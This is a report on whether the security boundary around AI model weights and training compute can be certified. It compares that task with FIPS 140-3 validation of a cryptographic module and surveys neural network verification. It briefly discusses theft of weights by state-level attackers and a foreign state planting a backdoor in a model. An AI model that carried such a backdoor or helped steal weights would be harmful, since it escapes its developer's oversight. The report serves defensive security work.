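# Certifying the Security Boundary Around AI Model Weights and Training Compute

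## What is protected, from whom, and what a security certificate claims

A security certificate is a signed statement that an independent body has tested a named product or system against published requirements and that it met them. Such certificates are routine for small, well-defined devices. For example, a cryptographic module, the part of a machine that does its encryption, can be certified under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for such modules. As of October 2026, no AI developer appears to hold an equivalent certificate for the boundary around the systems that train the most capable AI models and store their weights. Whether anyone could honestly issue one depends on what needs protecting, from whom, and how much of the system a tester can examine.

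### Weights, checkpoints and training compute

A modern AI model is a neural network. It has an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations, and weights, which are a very long list of numbers that those operations use. During training, a program feeds the network data in batches and adjusts the weights slightly after each one. After weeks or months, the developer stops and keeps the result. The software also saves checkpoints, which are complete snapshots of the weights, so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. A late checkpoint can be nearly as good as the finished model, so it needs the same protection. Training compute consists of the specialised chips used for training, the servers and network that join them, and the software that hands out the work.

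*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on the weights because they hold the results of all the expensive work of building a model. It cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year), and reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids those costs. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and hardware to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The stolen copy then runs without the owner's monitoring or restrictions.

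Thieves can also take a developer's know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the theft of weights. Stolen weights can be used immediately, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to a group with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though such a group can keep using it for several generations of models. Know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, while weights can be kept on a few guarded servers. Weights are also large (terabytes for a frontier model), and most people who use a model need only its answers. Weights are therefore much better suited to a certified boundary than know-how is. Such a boundary cannot protect weights that the developer has already published.

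### Three ways to lose

Security engineers classify harms as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Anderson (1972) used the same division in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, which describes an outside attacker as someone who aims to acquire information, modify it, or deny a computer's services to its legitimate users.

Theft of weights is a loss of confidentiality. The owner still has the file and may not notice the theft, and no later repair can retrieve the copy. Tampering with the weights, or with the data used to train them, is a loss of integrity. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor for use in wartime. Because the backdoor costs the developer nothing in peacetime, the developer has little commercial reason to look for it. Wrecking a training run or deleting the checkpoints causes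 a loss of availability.

Unauthorised use fits the scheme less neatly. An intruder who runs private jobs on a training cluster reduces availability, because the owner cannot use those chips at the same time. If an intruder queries a secret model and keeps the answers, that breaches confidentiality even though the weights never leave the system.

The distinction matters because a measure against one loss can worsen another. Keeping three backup copies of a checkpoint protects against deletion but gives a thief more places to steal it from. RAND's strictest benchmark instead puts security well ahead of availability, and bars staff from plugging an outside device into the isolated network even to debug a critical fault in production. A claim about "AI security" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which loss it concerns. RAND's 2024 scale covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights.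 The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers all three objectives and extends them to research code and to incoming and outgoing data.

### Attackers and security levels

Security claims need a specified attacker, because no system is secure against everyone. RAND defines five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class corresponds to the security level with the same number, from SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both scales unchanged in 2026.

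| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 can likely thwart these attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 can likely thwart most of them |
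| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | SL3 can likely thwart them |
| OC4, standard operations of leading state institutions | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4 can likely thwart most of them |
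| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them |

RAND attached a benchmark, a list of concrete measures, to each level. Its researchers listed 38 ways to get at weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and interviewed 32 experts. Experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. As a rule, RAND then put a measure against an attack into the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that attack. The benchmarks are cumulative. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight.

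Each level is defined both by an outcome (this attacker will probably fail) and by a checklist, and the two are easy to confuse. A tester can go through the checklist but can't test the outcome by hiring a thousand people with a billion dollars to attack the system. The link between the checklist and the outcome therefore rests on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", which is a reason for caution about issuing a certificate that says "SL4".

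The word "most" can also mislead, because RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, and RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. If a defence stops each attempt with 99 per cent probability and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18 per cent over twenty attempts and about 63 per cent over a hundred. A single developer is unlikely to face all hundred, but it may well face more than one. The scale also measures operations in human labour and dollars. Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. If so, the same budget will buy a more capable attack each year, and an old rating will gradually become outdated.

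Nobody seems to have reached SL5, the top level. RAND wrote in 2024 that it was not yet possible, and Nevo writes that no existing facility or plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

### The parts of a certificate

A useful certificate for a network encryptor, a device that scrambles traffic between two buildings, has five parts. It identifies the exact model and version. It defines a boundary, so that a reader knows whether, say, the power supply and the management software are included. It lists claims about which algorithms the device uses, which operations it performs, and how it responds when somebody opens the case. It supports those claims with evidence from design documents and test results. Finally, it relies on an independent tester who did not build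 the device and does not profit from its passing. A certificate missing any of these parts loses most of its value. Without a boundary in particular, a vendor can meet every claim by excluding the weak component.

People use "certified" loosely for at least four arrangements. Validation applies to a product. A laboratory tests a specimen, and the result carries over to every identical unit. Accreditation applies to a facility or a working system of machines and people, and means that a responsible authority has decided that this particular facility or system may hold protected material. An audit applies to an organisation. The auditor checks whether it follows its stated procedures, usually by sampling records and interviewing staff. Self-declaration involves no outside tester, and includes the voluntary safety policies in which AI companies set their own security commitments.

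The draft SL5 standard mixes several of these. It calls for encryptors with FIPS 140-3 validation, which requires testing by an outside laboratory. For buildings, it borrows from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold secrets, but lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager act as the accrediting authority. Both requirements may be sensible, but they don't give an outsider the same assurance, because the developer approves its own buildings. Another study by RAND, on compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear, chemicals and health care, lists security requirements and the verification of compliance as separate elements of a working regime. The draft is much further along with the requirements than with verification.

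Certificates for the parts of a system do not add up to a certificate for the whole. A well-audited company could run a data centre with validated encryptors in an accredited building and still have a forgotten copy of the weights on a less guarded server. RAND makes the same point about attacks, that strength against one kind does not make up for a gap against another.

### The trusted computing base and Anderson's three demands

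The trusted computing base is the set of parts inside a boundary that must work correctly for the security claim to be true. "Trusted" means only that the claim depends on these parts. Other parts can fail without affecting the claim. For example, a broken screen in the control room doesn't make the weights easier to steal. A small trusted computing base gives testers less to check and attackers fewer places to look for mistakes.

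The reasoning behind this goes back to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A specialist panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), assumed that any user might be hostile and might write programs to take over the operating system. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to read, change or run something, and blocks the attempt if the program's user doesn't have permission for that kind of access.

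Such a mechanism must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter the check doesn't need to get past it. It must always be invoked, because any program that escapes the check is part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. And it must be small enough to be completely analyzed and tested. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is, in Anderson's words, "no basis for certifying" the system. In the second volume of the report, Anderson equates being small enough with being capable of proof.

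The panel applied these demands to a commercial machine of the day, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always in force. If the operating system itself is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The machine also failed the demand for resistance to tampering, since several teams had already broken in.

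Break-in exercises could not show that a system was secure. Every "tiger team" known to the panel had succeeded, but the report argues that even a failed attack would have proved little, because the result depends on who is in the team and failing to find a flaw does not show that none exists. The panel wanted a proof that the design was secure, followed by a demonstration that the built system matched the design. It saw one modest option on existing machines, a system that only answered queries and did not let users run their own programs, provided that everyone who designed it or maintained the software beneath it had clearance. Even a working reference monitor would leave much to other safeguards. The panel assumed that the system could identify its users, that guards and locks protected the equipment, and that the hardware worked.

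By this measure an AI developer starts from a bad position. Nevo puts the codebases of leading laboratories at up to billions of lines, thousands of times the size of the program that the panel thought too big to certify. That is too much code to analyse, so any certificate would have to rest on a much smaller mechanism between the weights and everything else. If that mechanism guards the weights simply as a file, a tester need not understand them. But if the security claim relies on how the model behaves, for instance on its refusing certain requests, the model is part of the security mechanism, and its terabytes of weights have to pass the test that GCOS III failed.

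## How a cryptographic module is specified and validated

Governments have certified cryptographic modules since the 1990s, and certificate numbers have now passed 5,400. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive but unclassified data must use certified modules. FIPS 140-3 is short and takes nearly all its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and its test methods from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759.

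ISO/IEC 19790 divides the requirements into eleven areas, such as interfaces, physical security and self-tests. A laboratory rates the module from Level 1 to Level 4 in each area that applies, and the lowest rating becomes the overall level. The vendor must also publish a security policy, the part of the specification that buyers can read.

Crypto4A, a Canadian company, makes a sealed device called QASM that stores keys and uses them on request. Crypto4A's 222-page *QASM Cryptographic Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* claims Level 3 in eight of the eleven areas and marks the other three as not applicable. QASM is a good example because it is recent and has many functions for a device of its kind.

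### The boundary and what crosses it

QASM's cryptographic boundary is its aluminium housing. A vendor may exclude a part inside the boundary if it can show that the part does not affect security, but Crypto4A excludes nothing, so its security claim covers the processor, the flash storage and the two chips that monitor for tampering. A metal box is easy to check, but a software module's boundary is a set of program files, and the tester has to rely on the vendor's list of them.

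The vendor then documents every point where signals or power enter or leave the module, both as a physical port and as a logical interface, which is a category of information. ISO/IEC 19790 distinguishes data input, data output, control input, control output and status output, and lists power separately. QASM has a single connector, which carries six PCIe links, four USB links, several slower connections and the power supply. Commands, data, results and status codes all travel over the same PCIe and USB links, so the interfaces are separated by the communication protocol rather than by the wiring. A tester therefore has to check how the firmware sorts the traffic.

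### Roles and services

A service is an operation the module offers, and a role is a set of permissions to use services. QASM has three roles. The Owner updates the firmware and can erase the device, the Security Officer manages the access policy and the user list, and Access Users perform operations such as generating keys, encrypting and signing. Each operator logs in by signing a request with a private key.

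The policy supports its login claim by calculating the odds of guessing a key. The weakest permitted key has a strength of 112 bits, so a random guess succeeds with probability 1 in 2^112. The module handles at most 2^16 attempts a minute, so an attacker's chance of success is about 1 in 2^96 per minute, far below the target of 1 in 100,000. This calculation doesn't cover theft of an operator's private key, which would let an attacker log in on the first attempt.

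The services table takes up more than a hundred pages because, for each service, Crypto4A lists whether each role may generate, read, write, use or erase each key. Here are five of the rows in simplified form, with a test that follows from each.

| Service | Input and output | Roles and secrets | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Takes a message, returns a short digest | All three roles; no keys involved | Send messages with known digests and compare |
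| Symmetric encryption and decryption | Takes an AES key and data, returns the result | All three roles may use AES keys; the row gives no right to read them | Compare results with known answers; check that no key appears in the output |
| RSA key pair generation | Takes a key size, returns a key pair | All three roles; creates a private and a public key | Sign with the private key and verify with the public one; request an unlisted size and expect a refusal |
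| Generate random data | Takes a number of bits, returns that many | All three roles; creates, uses and erases the generator's seed | Load a fixed seed and compare with the known answer; assess the source of the seeds separately |
| Zeroize module | No data in or out | Owner only; erases a key on which all stored user objects depend | Store objects, erase, and try to retrieve them; repeat as an Access User and expect a refusal |

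The last column is a reconstruction, since laboratories do not publish their test reports. It shows why vendors have to write the table in such detail. From each row, a tester can identify an operation that should work, a user who should be refused, and a secret that should not leave the module.

Crypto4A also states that the module offers no services beyond those listed in the table. Because the list is meant to be complete, a tester who finds an extra command in the firmware has found a failure, whatever the command does.

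### States and the erasure of secrets

ISO/IEC 19790 also requires a finite state model, which lists every state the module can be in (such as switched off, testing itself, ready for a user or in error) and the events that move it from one to another. The vendor gives the full model to the laboratory. QASM's public policy has no state diagram, but a reader can work out part of one. The module tests itself at power-on and, if the tests pass, enters its approved mode, where it stays until a reboot. It blocks data output while it loads new firmware or erases keys. If it detects an intrusion, it erases its root keys and restarts, and from then on it can load only a tamper image instead of its normal firmware.

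A laboratory can force these changes and check which state the module enters. It can cut the power, submit firmware with a bad signature, open the case, or ask the vendor for a special build in which a self-test fails.

Each state in the finite state model stands for a huge number of actual memory contents, including every possible set of stored keys. The model is useful only if the module treats all of those contents alike in every way that matters for security. The laboratory has to read the documentation and source code to judge whether the design ensures this.

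In ISO/IEC 19790, the term "sensitive security parameters" covers secret keys, which an attacker must neither learn nor change, and public keys, which an attacker must not change. Crypto4A lists these parameters in a separate inventory that gives each one's size, where it is stored, how it enters and leaves the module, and how it is erased. Secret keys enter or leave the module only in encrypted form.

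Erasure, or "zeroisation", works through a chain of keys. A master key encrypts everything users store on the device, and a second, 256-bit key decrypts the master key. When the module erases the second key, all the stored objects become unreadable at once, even though the encrypted data is still on the flash chip. The same method would work for encrypted model weights of any size, but it wouldn't affect decrypted copies elsewhere.

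The Owner can order this erasure with a signed command. Anyone standing next to the appliance can also trigger it without logging in, by holding down the power button and a pinhole button for five seconds. The designers accepted a risk to availability to protect confidentiality, which is sensible if the keys are backed up but much less so if they aren't.

### Self-tests

A laboratory tests a specimen once, but chips fail and files get corrupted later, so the module has to repeat some tests on itself. When QASM starts, it first checks that its firmware is intact. It checks the first piece of start-up code with a simple checksum, which catches accidental damage but not forgery, since anyone can compute the checksum of altered code. It checks the main firmware with a cryptographic tag that depends on a secret key.

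Next, the module runs each algorithm on a stored input and compares the result with the stored correct output. If they differ, the implementation is faulty and the module should not operate. QASM repeats nearly all of these known-answer tests every twelve hours. A new key pair has no known answer, so after generating the pair, the module tests it by using one key to undo or verify an operation done with the other.

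Random number generation is harder to test. QASM's random bits come from an ordinary algorithm fed with unpredictable data from a physical source. The algorithm gives the same output for the same seed, so known-answer tests work on it. They don't work on the physical source, because any sequence could occur by chance. The source has a separate certificate, and Crypto4A credits it with 239.87 bits of unpredictability in each 256-bit sample. While the source is running, the module checks for obvious faults, such as the same value coming up six times in a row. These checks would catch a stuck source, but not one whose random-looking output an attacker could predict.

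### The four levels

The levels differ most in what they require of the physical device, and also in how operators identify themselves.

| Level | Physical requirements | Login |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components; nothing physical for a pure software module | None required |
| 2 | Opaque cover, with seals, coatings or locks that show evidence of tampering | By role |
| 3 | Strong enclosure or hard resin that is likely to wreck the module if someone removes it; opening a cover triggers erasure; protection or testing against abnormal temperature and voltage | By individual identity |
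| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and triggers erasure; active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and against deliberately induced faults | By individual identity, with more than one factor |

Validated modules vary widely in physical security. NIST's *Certificate #5312* is for a Level 1 module with physical security marked "N/A", so a buyer cannot tell from "FIPS validated" alone whether a module resists physical tampering.

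QASM leaves the factory with two tamper labels on its housing. It shuts down if the temperature falls below −10 °C or rises above 70 °C, or if either of two supply voltages goes outside its permitted range. Chilled memory chips hold their contents for longer after the power goes off, which gives a thief time to read them. A brief voltage change can make a processor skip an instruction, perhaps the one that checks a signature.

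These levels describe a module's security mechanisms. They do not convert to RAND's SL1 to SL5, which are defined by the attackers a system can withstand, so using a Level 3 module does not make a data centre SL3.

### From laboratory to certificate

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which issues the certificates. Validation starts with the algorithms. A NIST server sends test inputs, the vendor's implementation processes them, and the server compares the results with its own. Each implementation that passes gets a number. QASM has three numbers for RSA because it can do the calculation in three ways, each of which could have its own bugs. Two of the three use help from hardware, which is different in each case.

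The vendor then hires an accredited laboratory to test the whole module and examine its documents. For QASM this was atsec, according to sec-certs' *QASM Cryptographic Module* (2026), a page on a website that collects certificate data. Because the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, the laboratory has some reason to be accommodating, and the government review that follows is a check on this. The laboratory submits its report, government reviewers send back comments, and the laboratory and vendor answer them until the reviewers are satisfied. The revision history that Crypto4A (2022) published for an earlier QASM shows four rounds of government comments between January and June 2022, with two sets of laboratory comments in between. It lists every resulting change to the policy as minor.

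The validation queues are long. On 16 November 2026, NIST's *IUT List* (2026) showed 223 modules under test in laboratories ("IUT" stands for implementation under test), down slightly from 232 on 9 June, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026). Some of the November entries dated from March 2024. But NIST describes the list as a marketing service for vendors and does not know when a report will arrive, so an old entry may be a stalled project.

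After the laboratory submits its report, the module moves to a second queue. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had 181 entries on 30 November, nine of them unnamed. The 172 named modules break down as follows:

| Status on 30 November 2026 | Modules |
|---|---|
| In review | 69 |
| Waiting for the laboratory to deal with comments | 52 |
| Waiting for the CMVP to deal with comments | 19 |
| Waiting for review to begin | 13 |
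| Waiting for resubmission | 13 |
| Waiting for payment of a fee | 3 |
| In final processing | 3 |

Government reviewers are not the only cause of delay, because NIST starts a review only after the laboratory has paid a fee. One solid-state drive had been waiting for its review to begin since August 2025, but the list doesn't show whether it was waiting on NIST or the laboratory.

Most entries on both lists are encryption libraries, drives, network equipment and key-storage devices. No entry looks like a system for holding or training an AI model. A June entry, the Vera PSC Cryptographic Module from the AI chip maker Nvidia, came fairly close, but neither November list names it. Nvidia may have finished the validation or dropped it, or the module may be one of the nine unnamed entries.

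At the end of the process, the CMVP publishes a certificate and the security policy. The CMVP issued QASM's certificate, number 5497, on 19 August 2026, and it expires on 18 August 2031.

NIST announced years in advance that agencies could use modules certified under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, in new systems until 21 September 2026, after which the certificates would move to a Historical List. The devices did not stop working, but the change affects purchasing. NIST defines historical modules as ones that agencies "should not include" in new procurements, as Allison explained before the date in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*. The security level of the old certificate makes no difference, according to the consultancy Encryption Consulting. An AI developer following the draft SL5 standard also could not rely on a historical certificate for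 its encryptors.

### A closed list with open inputs

A module's specification lists a finite number of services, roles, ports and documented states, so a tester can in principle try every permitted and forbidden combination of role and service.

No laboratory will ever test more than a negligible fraction of the possible inputs to AES-128, the smallest version of the standard US cipher. The cipher takes a 128-bit key and a 128-bit block of data, so there are 2^256 possible pairs, a number with 78 digits. That count is for a single block, whereas QASM's entry for one mode of AES covers messages of up to 65,536 bits.

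Laboratories can still test AES because its specification gives the right answer for every pair. The published standard for the cipher includes an example with the following values, in hexadecimal notation:

- Key: 000102030405060708090a0b0c0d0e0f
- Block: 00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff
- Correct output: 69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a

Any other output is wrong, and checking this requires no judgement. A tester can also draw a pair that no one has used before and compute the right answer with a separate program, so the vendor cannot pass by memorising the test.

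A small sample of tests can be very effective because AES repeatedly looks up values in a fixed table of 256 entries. Encrypting one block with AES-128 takes 200 lookups, including those that prepare the key. If a programmer has mistyped one entry and the lookups behave like random draws, a random test misses the error with probability (255/256)^200, or about 46 per cent. The chance that twenty random tests all miss it is about one in six million. NIST's tests are much more extensive, and include a chain of 100,000 encryptions in which each result feeds into the next.

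This reasoning works for mistakes that affect a fair share of inputs, but not for a deliberate trap. A saboteur could build a chip that encrypts every 128-bit block correctly except one, for which it outputs its key. A random test block would set off the trap with probability 1 in 2^128, so the chip would pass. Only someone who examined the design could hope to find the trap, which is one reason laboratories read source code as well as run tests.

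Confidence in a module's cryptography therefore depends on an independent definition of the right answer, a structure in which ordinary mistakes show up quickly, and a design small enough for people to inspect. The closed list of services makes validation manageable, but would not be enough on its own.

### Outside the certificate

QASM's certificate does not cover some attacks. An attacker can sometimes deduce a key by measuring a chip's power consumption or radio emissions, without opening the case. According to Encryption Consulting, FIPS 140-3 added testing against such non-invasive attacks at the higher levels. Yet QASM's certificate gives an overall Level 3 rating while marking the areas for non-invasive attacks and other attacks as not applicable. The overall rating covers only the areas that have a rating, so "Level 3" does not mean that a laboratory measured power leakage.

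There are also gaps within the listed services. QASM can sign with 8,192-bit RSA keys, which the rules permit, although Crypto4A notes that NIST's programme has no test for signatures of that size. The certificate also has a caveat, reproduced by sec-certs, that it gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside. If a customer imports a key that somebody else has already copied, the module can't stop that person from using the copy. Some certified products have also had flaws in functions that had been tested.

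The certificate applies to hardware version 1.1 with firmware 5.0.1.158. An operator can query the module for its version and mode, and if either differs from the policy, the module does not count as validated. Any other firmware needs its own validation, even if it fixes a security hole. The older entry in sec-certs' *QASM Cryptographic Module* covers hardware 1.0 with firmware 2.1.0 under FIPS 140-2, and nothing in it applies to the current product.

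The certificate's biggest omission is the equipment around QASM. Customers buy QASM inside an appliance that also contains one or more ordinary computers, which run Linux on Intel processors and connect QASM to the network. The certificate doesn't cover these computers because they are outside QASM's aluminium housing. An intruder who takes over one of them can't read the keys in QASM, but may be able to send it requests in the name of a logged-in operator, and QASM will decrypt or sign as requested.

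An AI developer could use such a module today to protect the key that encrypts its weights. But the developer's AI chips need decrypted weights to run the model. If QASM decrypted the weights, they would leave through its connector unencrypted. If it released the key to another machine, that machine would hold both the key and the weights. In either case, the weights would be outside the certified boundary, even though the certificate would still be valid.

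## Whether a neural network can be specified like a cryptographic module

QASM's certificate rests on a document in which the vendor wrote down everything the device does. An AI developer that wanted the same kind of certificate for a language model would need the same kind of document, and a short argument suggests that nobody can write it:

1. A laboratory validates a module by checking each service on a finite list against a stated correct result.
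2. A language model offers one service that matters, which is "continue this text".
3. Nobody has written down the correct result of that service.
4. Therefore a laboratory cannot validate the model's behaviour in the way it validates a module.

The argument holds with one repair, though its conclusion covers only behaviour and leaves a laboratory plenty of other things to certify.

To certify a service, laboratories need either a correct result for each input or an agreed property that a tester can measure. QASM's physical source of randomness has a certificate even though none of its outputs is right or wrong, because testers can measure its unpredictability. The service "continue this text" has no correct result for each input and no agreed property to measure.

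Splitting the service into translation, summarising, programming and so on would lengthen the list but never complete it, because a user can always ask for something that isn't on it. The software would also still perform the same operation for each task. An unlisted command in QASM's firmware is a failure, but if a user finds that a model can also play chess, it is unclear whether that is a fault or a benefit.

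### A services table for a model

The table below is an attempt to describe an imaginary machine that stores a model and answers customers' requests. It follows the layout of a module's services table, with an extra column for the source of the correct result.

| Service | Input and output | Roles and secrets | Source of the correct result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import weights | Takes an encrypted file and a signed fingerprint, returns "accepted" or "refused" | Release manager; uses a decryption key | The fingerprint | Change one bit of the file and expect a refusal |
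| Load model | Takes a model's name, returns "ready" or an error | Operator; decrypts the weights into the AI chips' memory | The access list | Ask as a customer and expect a refusal |
| Count tokens | Takes a text, returns a number | Customers; no secrets | The rules for splitting text into tokens | Compare with a separate program |
| Continue text | Takes up to 1,000 tokens, returns more tokens | Customers; uses the weights, with no right to read them | | |
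| Erase model | Takes a model's name, returns a confirmation | Operator; destroys the key to the weights | The access list and the key inventory | Erase, then try to load the model |

Four of the rows look much like QASM's. In the row for "continue text", the last two columns stay empty. A tester could write "send 10,000 prompts and have people grade the replies" in the test column, but that would measure how much the graders liked the model. It would not show that any reply was wrong in the way a ciphertext can be.

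Several AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave. Unlike the AES standard, which fixes the correct output for every key and input block, these documents are written in ordinary language and require the model to weigh considerations against each other. Two honest testers can therefore disagree about whether a reply complies.

### An exact function with no right answers

People often run together three facts about language models, and only one of them breaks the analogy with AES.

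The weights and the code define exactly what a model computes. Someone who has both can feed in a prompt, carry out the multiplications and additions, and get a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A rule such as "always take the most likely token" then determines the reply. Apart from rounding, a model is as well defined as AES. But the weights can't also serve as the specification of what the model ought to do. If whatever the weights produce counts as correct, every model meets the specification, including one whose weights a saboteur has altered.

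A vast number of possible inputs does not by itself mean that testing must fail. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000, or 10^5,000, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Laboratories test AES even though it has far more possible inputs, with about 10^19,728 messages of the greatest length that QASM accepts in one mode.

A language model has no definition of a correct answer that is independent of the model itself. If a model accepted only one-token prompts and had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a tester could record its reply to every possible prompt and still not know which replies were wrong. AES does have an independent definition, so a tester can check any output without seeing the others.

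Once there is a specification, the number of possible prompts makes a language model harder to test. Suppose a developer and a tester agree on a program that recognises forbidden replies, and 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce none. The tester can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such prompts would produce one. But an attacker does not choose prompts at random, and if there are 10^5,000 possible prompts, one thousandth of them is still 10^4,997. Random tests soon expose a programming error in AES, but they can miss a language model's mistakes, which may affect only a few odd phrasings.

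Even a more diligent developer could not supply the missing specification. If someone could write it precisely, they might not need to train a network at all. Engineers use deep learning mainly when "specifying the target function that the model aims to accurately approximate is effectively impossible", according to *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), a report on research directions. Its example is a program that detects pedestrians in images, for which a full specification would have to cover distance, viewing angle, partly hidden bodies and every human shape and pose. *Vehicle* (2022), a paper on a tool for connecting verifiers with theorem provers, likewise notes that developers typically use networks where a formal specification "remains elusive".

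### Certifying the file instead

A developer can avoid the problem by treating the weights as data. A certificate for a safe doesn't depend on what is in the safe, and QASM protects its customers' keys without any information about what the keys are for. In the imaginary services table, importing, loading and erasing a model each have a correct result, which a laboratory could check without prompting the model.

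The fingerprint in the first row is a short number, typically 256 bits, that a program computes from the whole file. In practice nobody can alter the file and keep the same fingerprint, so the machine can check terabytes of weights against this one number. A custody certificate could then cover the claims that only certain machines ever decrypt the weights, that only certain roles can order decryption, and that destroying the key makes the stored copies useless.

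These claims cover theft but only part of the problem of tampering. A matching fingerprint shows that the weights are the ones the release manager signed, but not that they were free of a backdoor when signed. Custody claims also don't cover dangerous advice that a perfectly guarded model gives a customer. Both limits seem acceptable if the certificate states them, because a boundary around weights is mainly there to prevent theft. A more awkward problem is that the claims assume the guarded model does nothing by itself.

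### Proofs about networks

Some researchers still hope to certify behaviour, one narrow property at a time. Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a set, whereas ordinary testing checks only a sample. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) defines the task as proving that, for every input x that satisfies a condition P, the network's output f(x) satisfies a condition Q. Both conditions have to come from outside the network.

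Most verifiers work by following ranges of values through the network. For example, a neuron might compute x − y and replace negative results with zero. If x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, the output lies between 0 and 2. Such ranges can be too wide. For the same x, a verifier that tracks only ranges will place x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always zero. The excess grows from layer to layer, and the verifier then has to split the inputs into smaller ranges and try again. Verification is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually "sound but incomplete", as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) puts it, meaning that their proofs are valid but they may fail to prove something true.

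An annual competition is a good guide to what these tools can do. In 2026 the organisers ran thirteen tools on 30 sets of problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The year before, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

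Outside the competition, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for proving that the language model GPT-2 still ranks the same next token as most likely when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. The method compares the top 20 tokens directly and uses a cruder bound to rule out the rest of the 50,257-token vocabulary.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove | Source |
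|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbot safety | About 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the same label | Ladner and colleagues |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise | Ladner and colleagues |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 leaves the label the same | Ladner and colleagues |
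| GPT-2 | 124 million | The likeliest next token stays the same near a sample prompt | *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changing between one and all 150,528 pixel values slightly leaves the label the same | Ladner and colleagues |

The parameter counts make verification look more advanced than it is. The vision transformers use the same basic design as language models, but their creators cut them to two or three layers and replaced a standard operation to make them easier to verify. They classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. Even GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Its weights take up a quarter of a gigabyte at two bytes per parameter, while a frontier model's take up terabytes.

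Most of the properties also require only that an answer stay the same, not that it be correct. The GPT-2 proofs cover neighbourhoods of 50 sample inputs for each neighbourhood size, and nearly all the points in them lie between words, so they match no text a user could type. ACAS Xu is the exception because its task is narrow and people understand it. Its networks take five numbers about two aircraft and choose a turn, so an engineer can say in advance which advice would be unacceptable in which situation.

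Part of the difficulty with language models comes from attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. An attention head, one unit of this mechanism, compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each of the others. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard even for a single head with two tokens, if the query and the other token can both vary within boxes. If the query is fixed, or the changes are limited to a list of permitted word substitutions, the worst case can be computed exactly in reasonable time. The paper also computes bounds for all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2, which were typically four to twenty times tighter than those from earlier methods. When a bound is loose, a tester can't tell whether the model is fragile or the proof is weak. Each bound still covers only one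 head, and a certificate for a whole model would have to combine them all.

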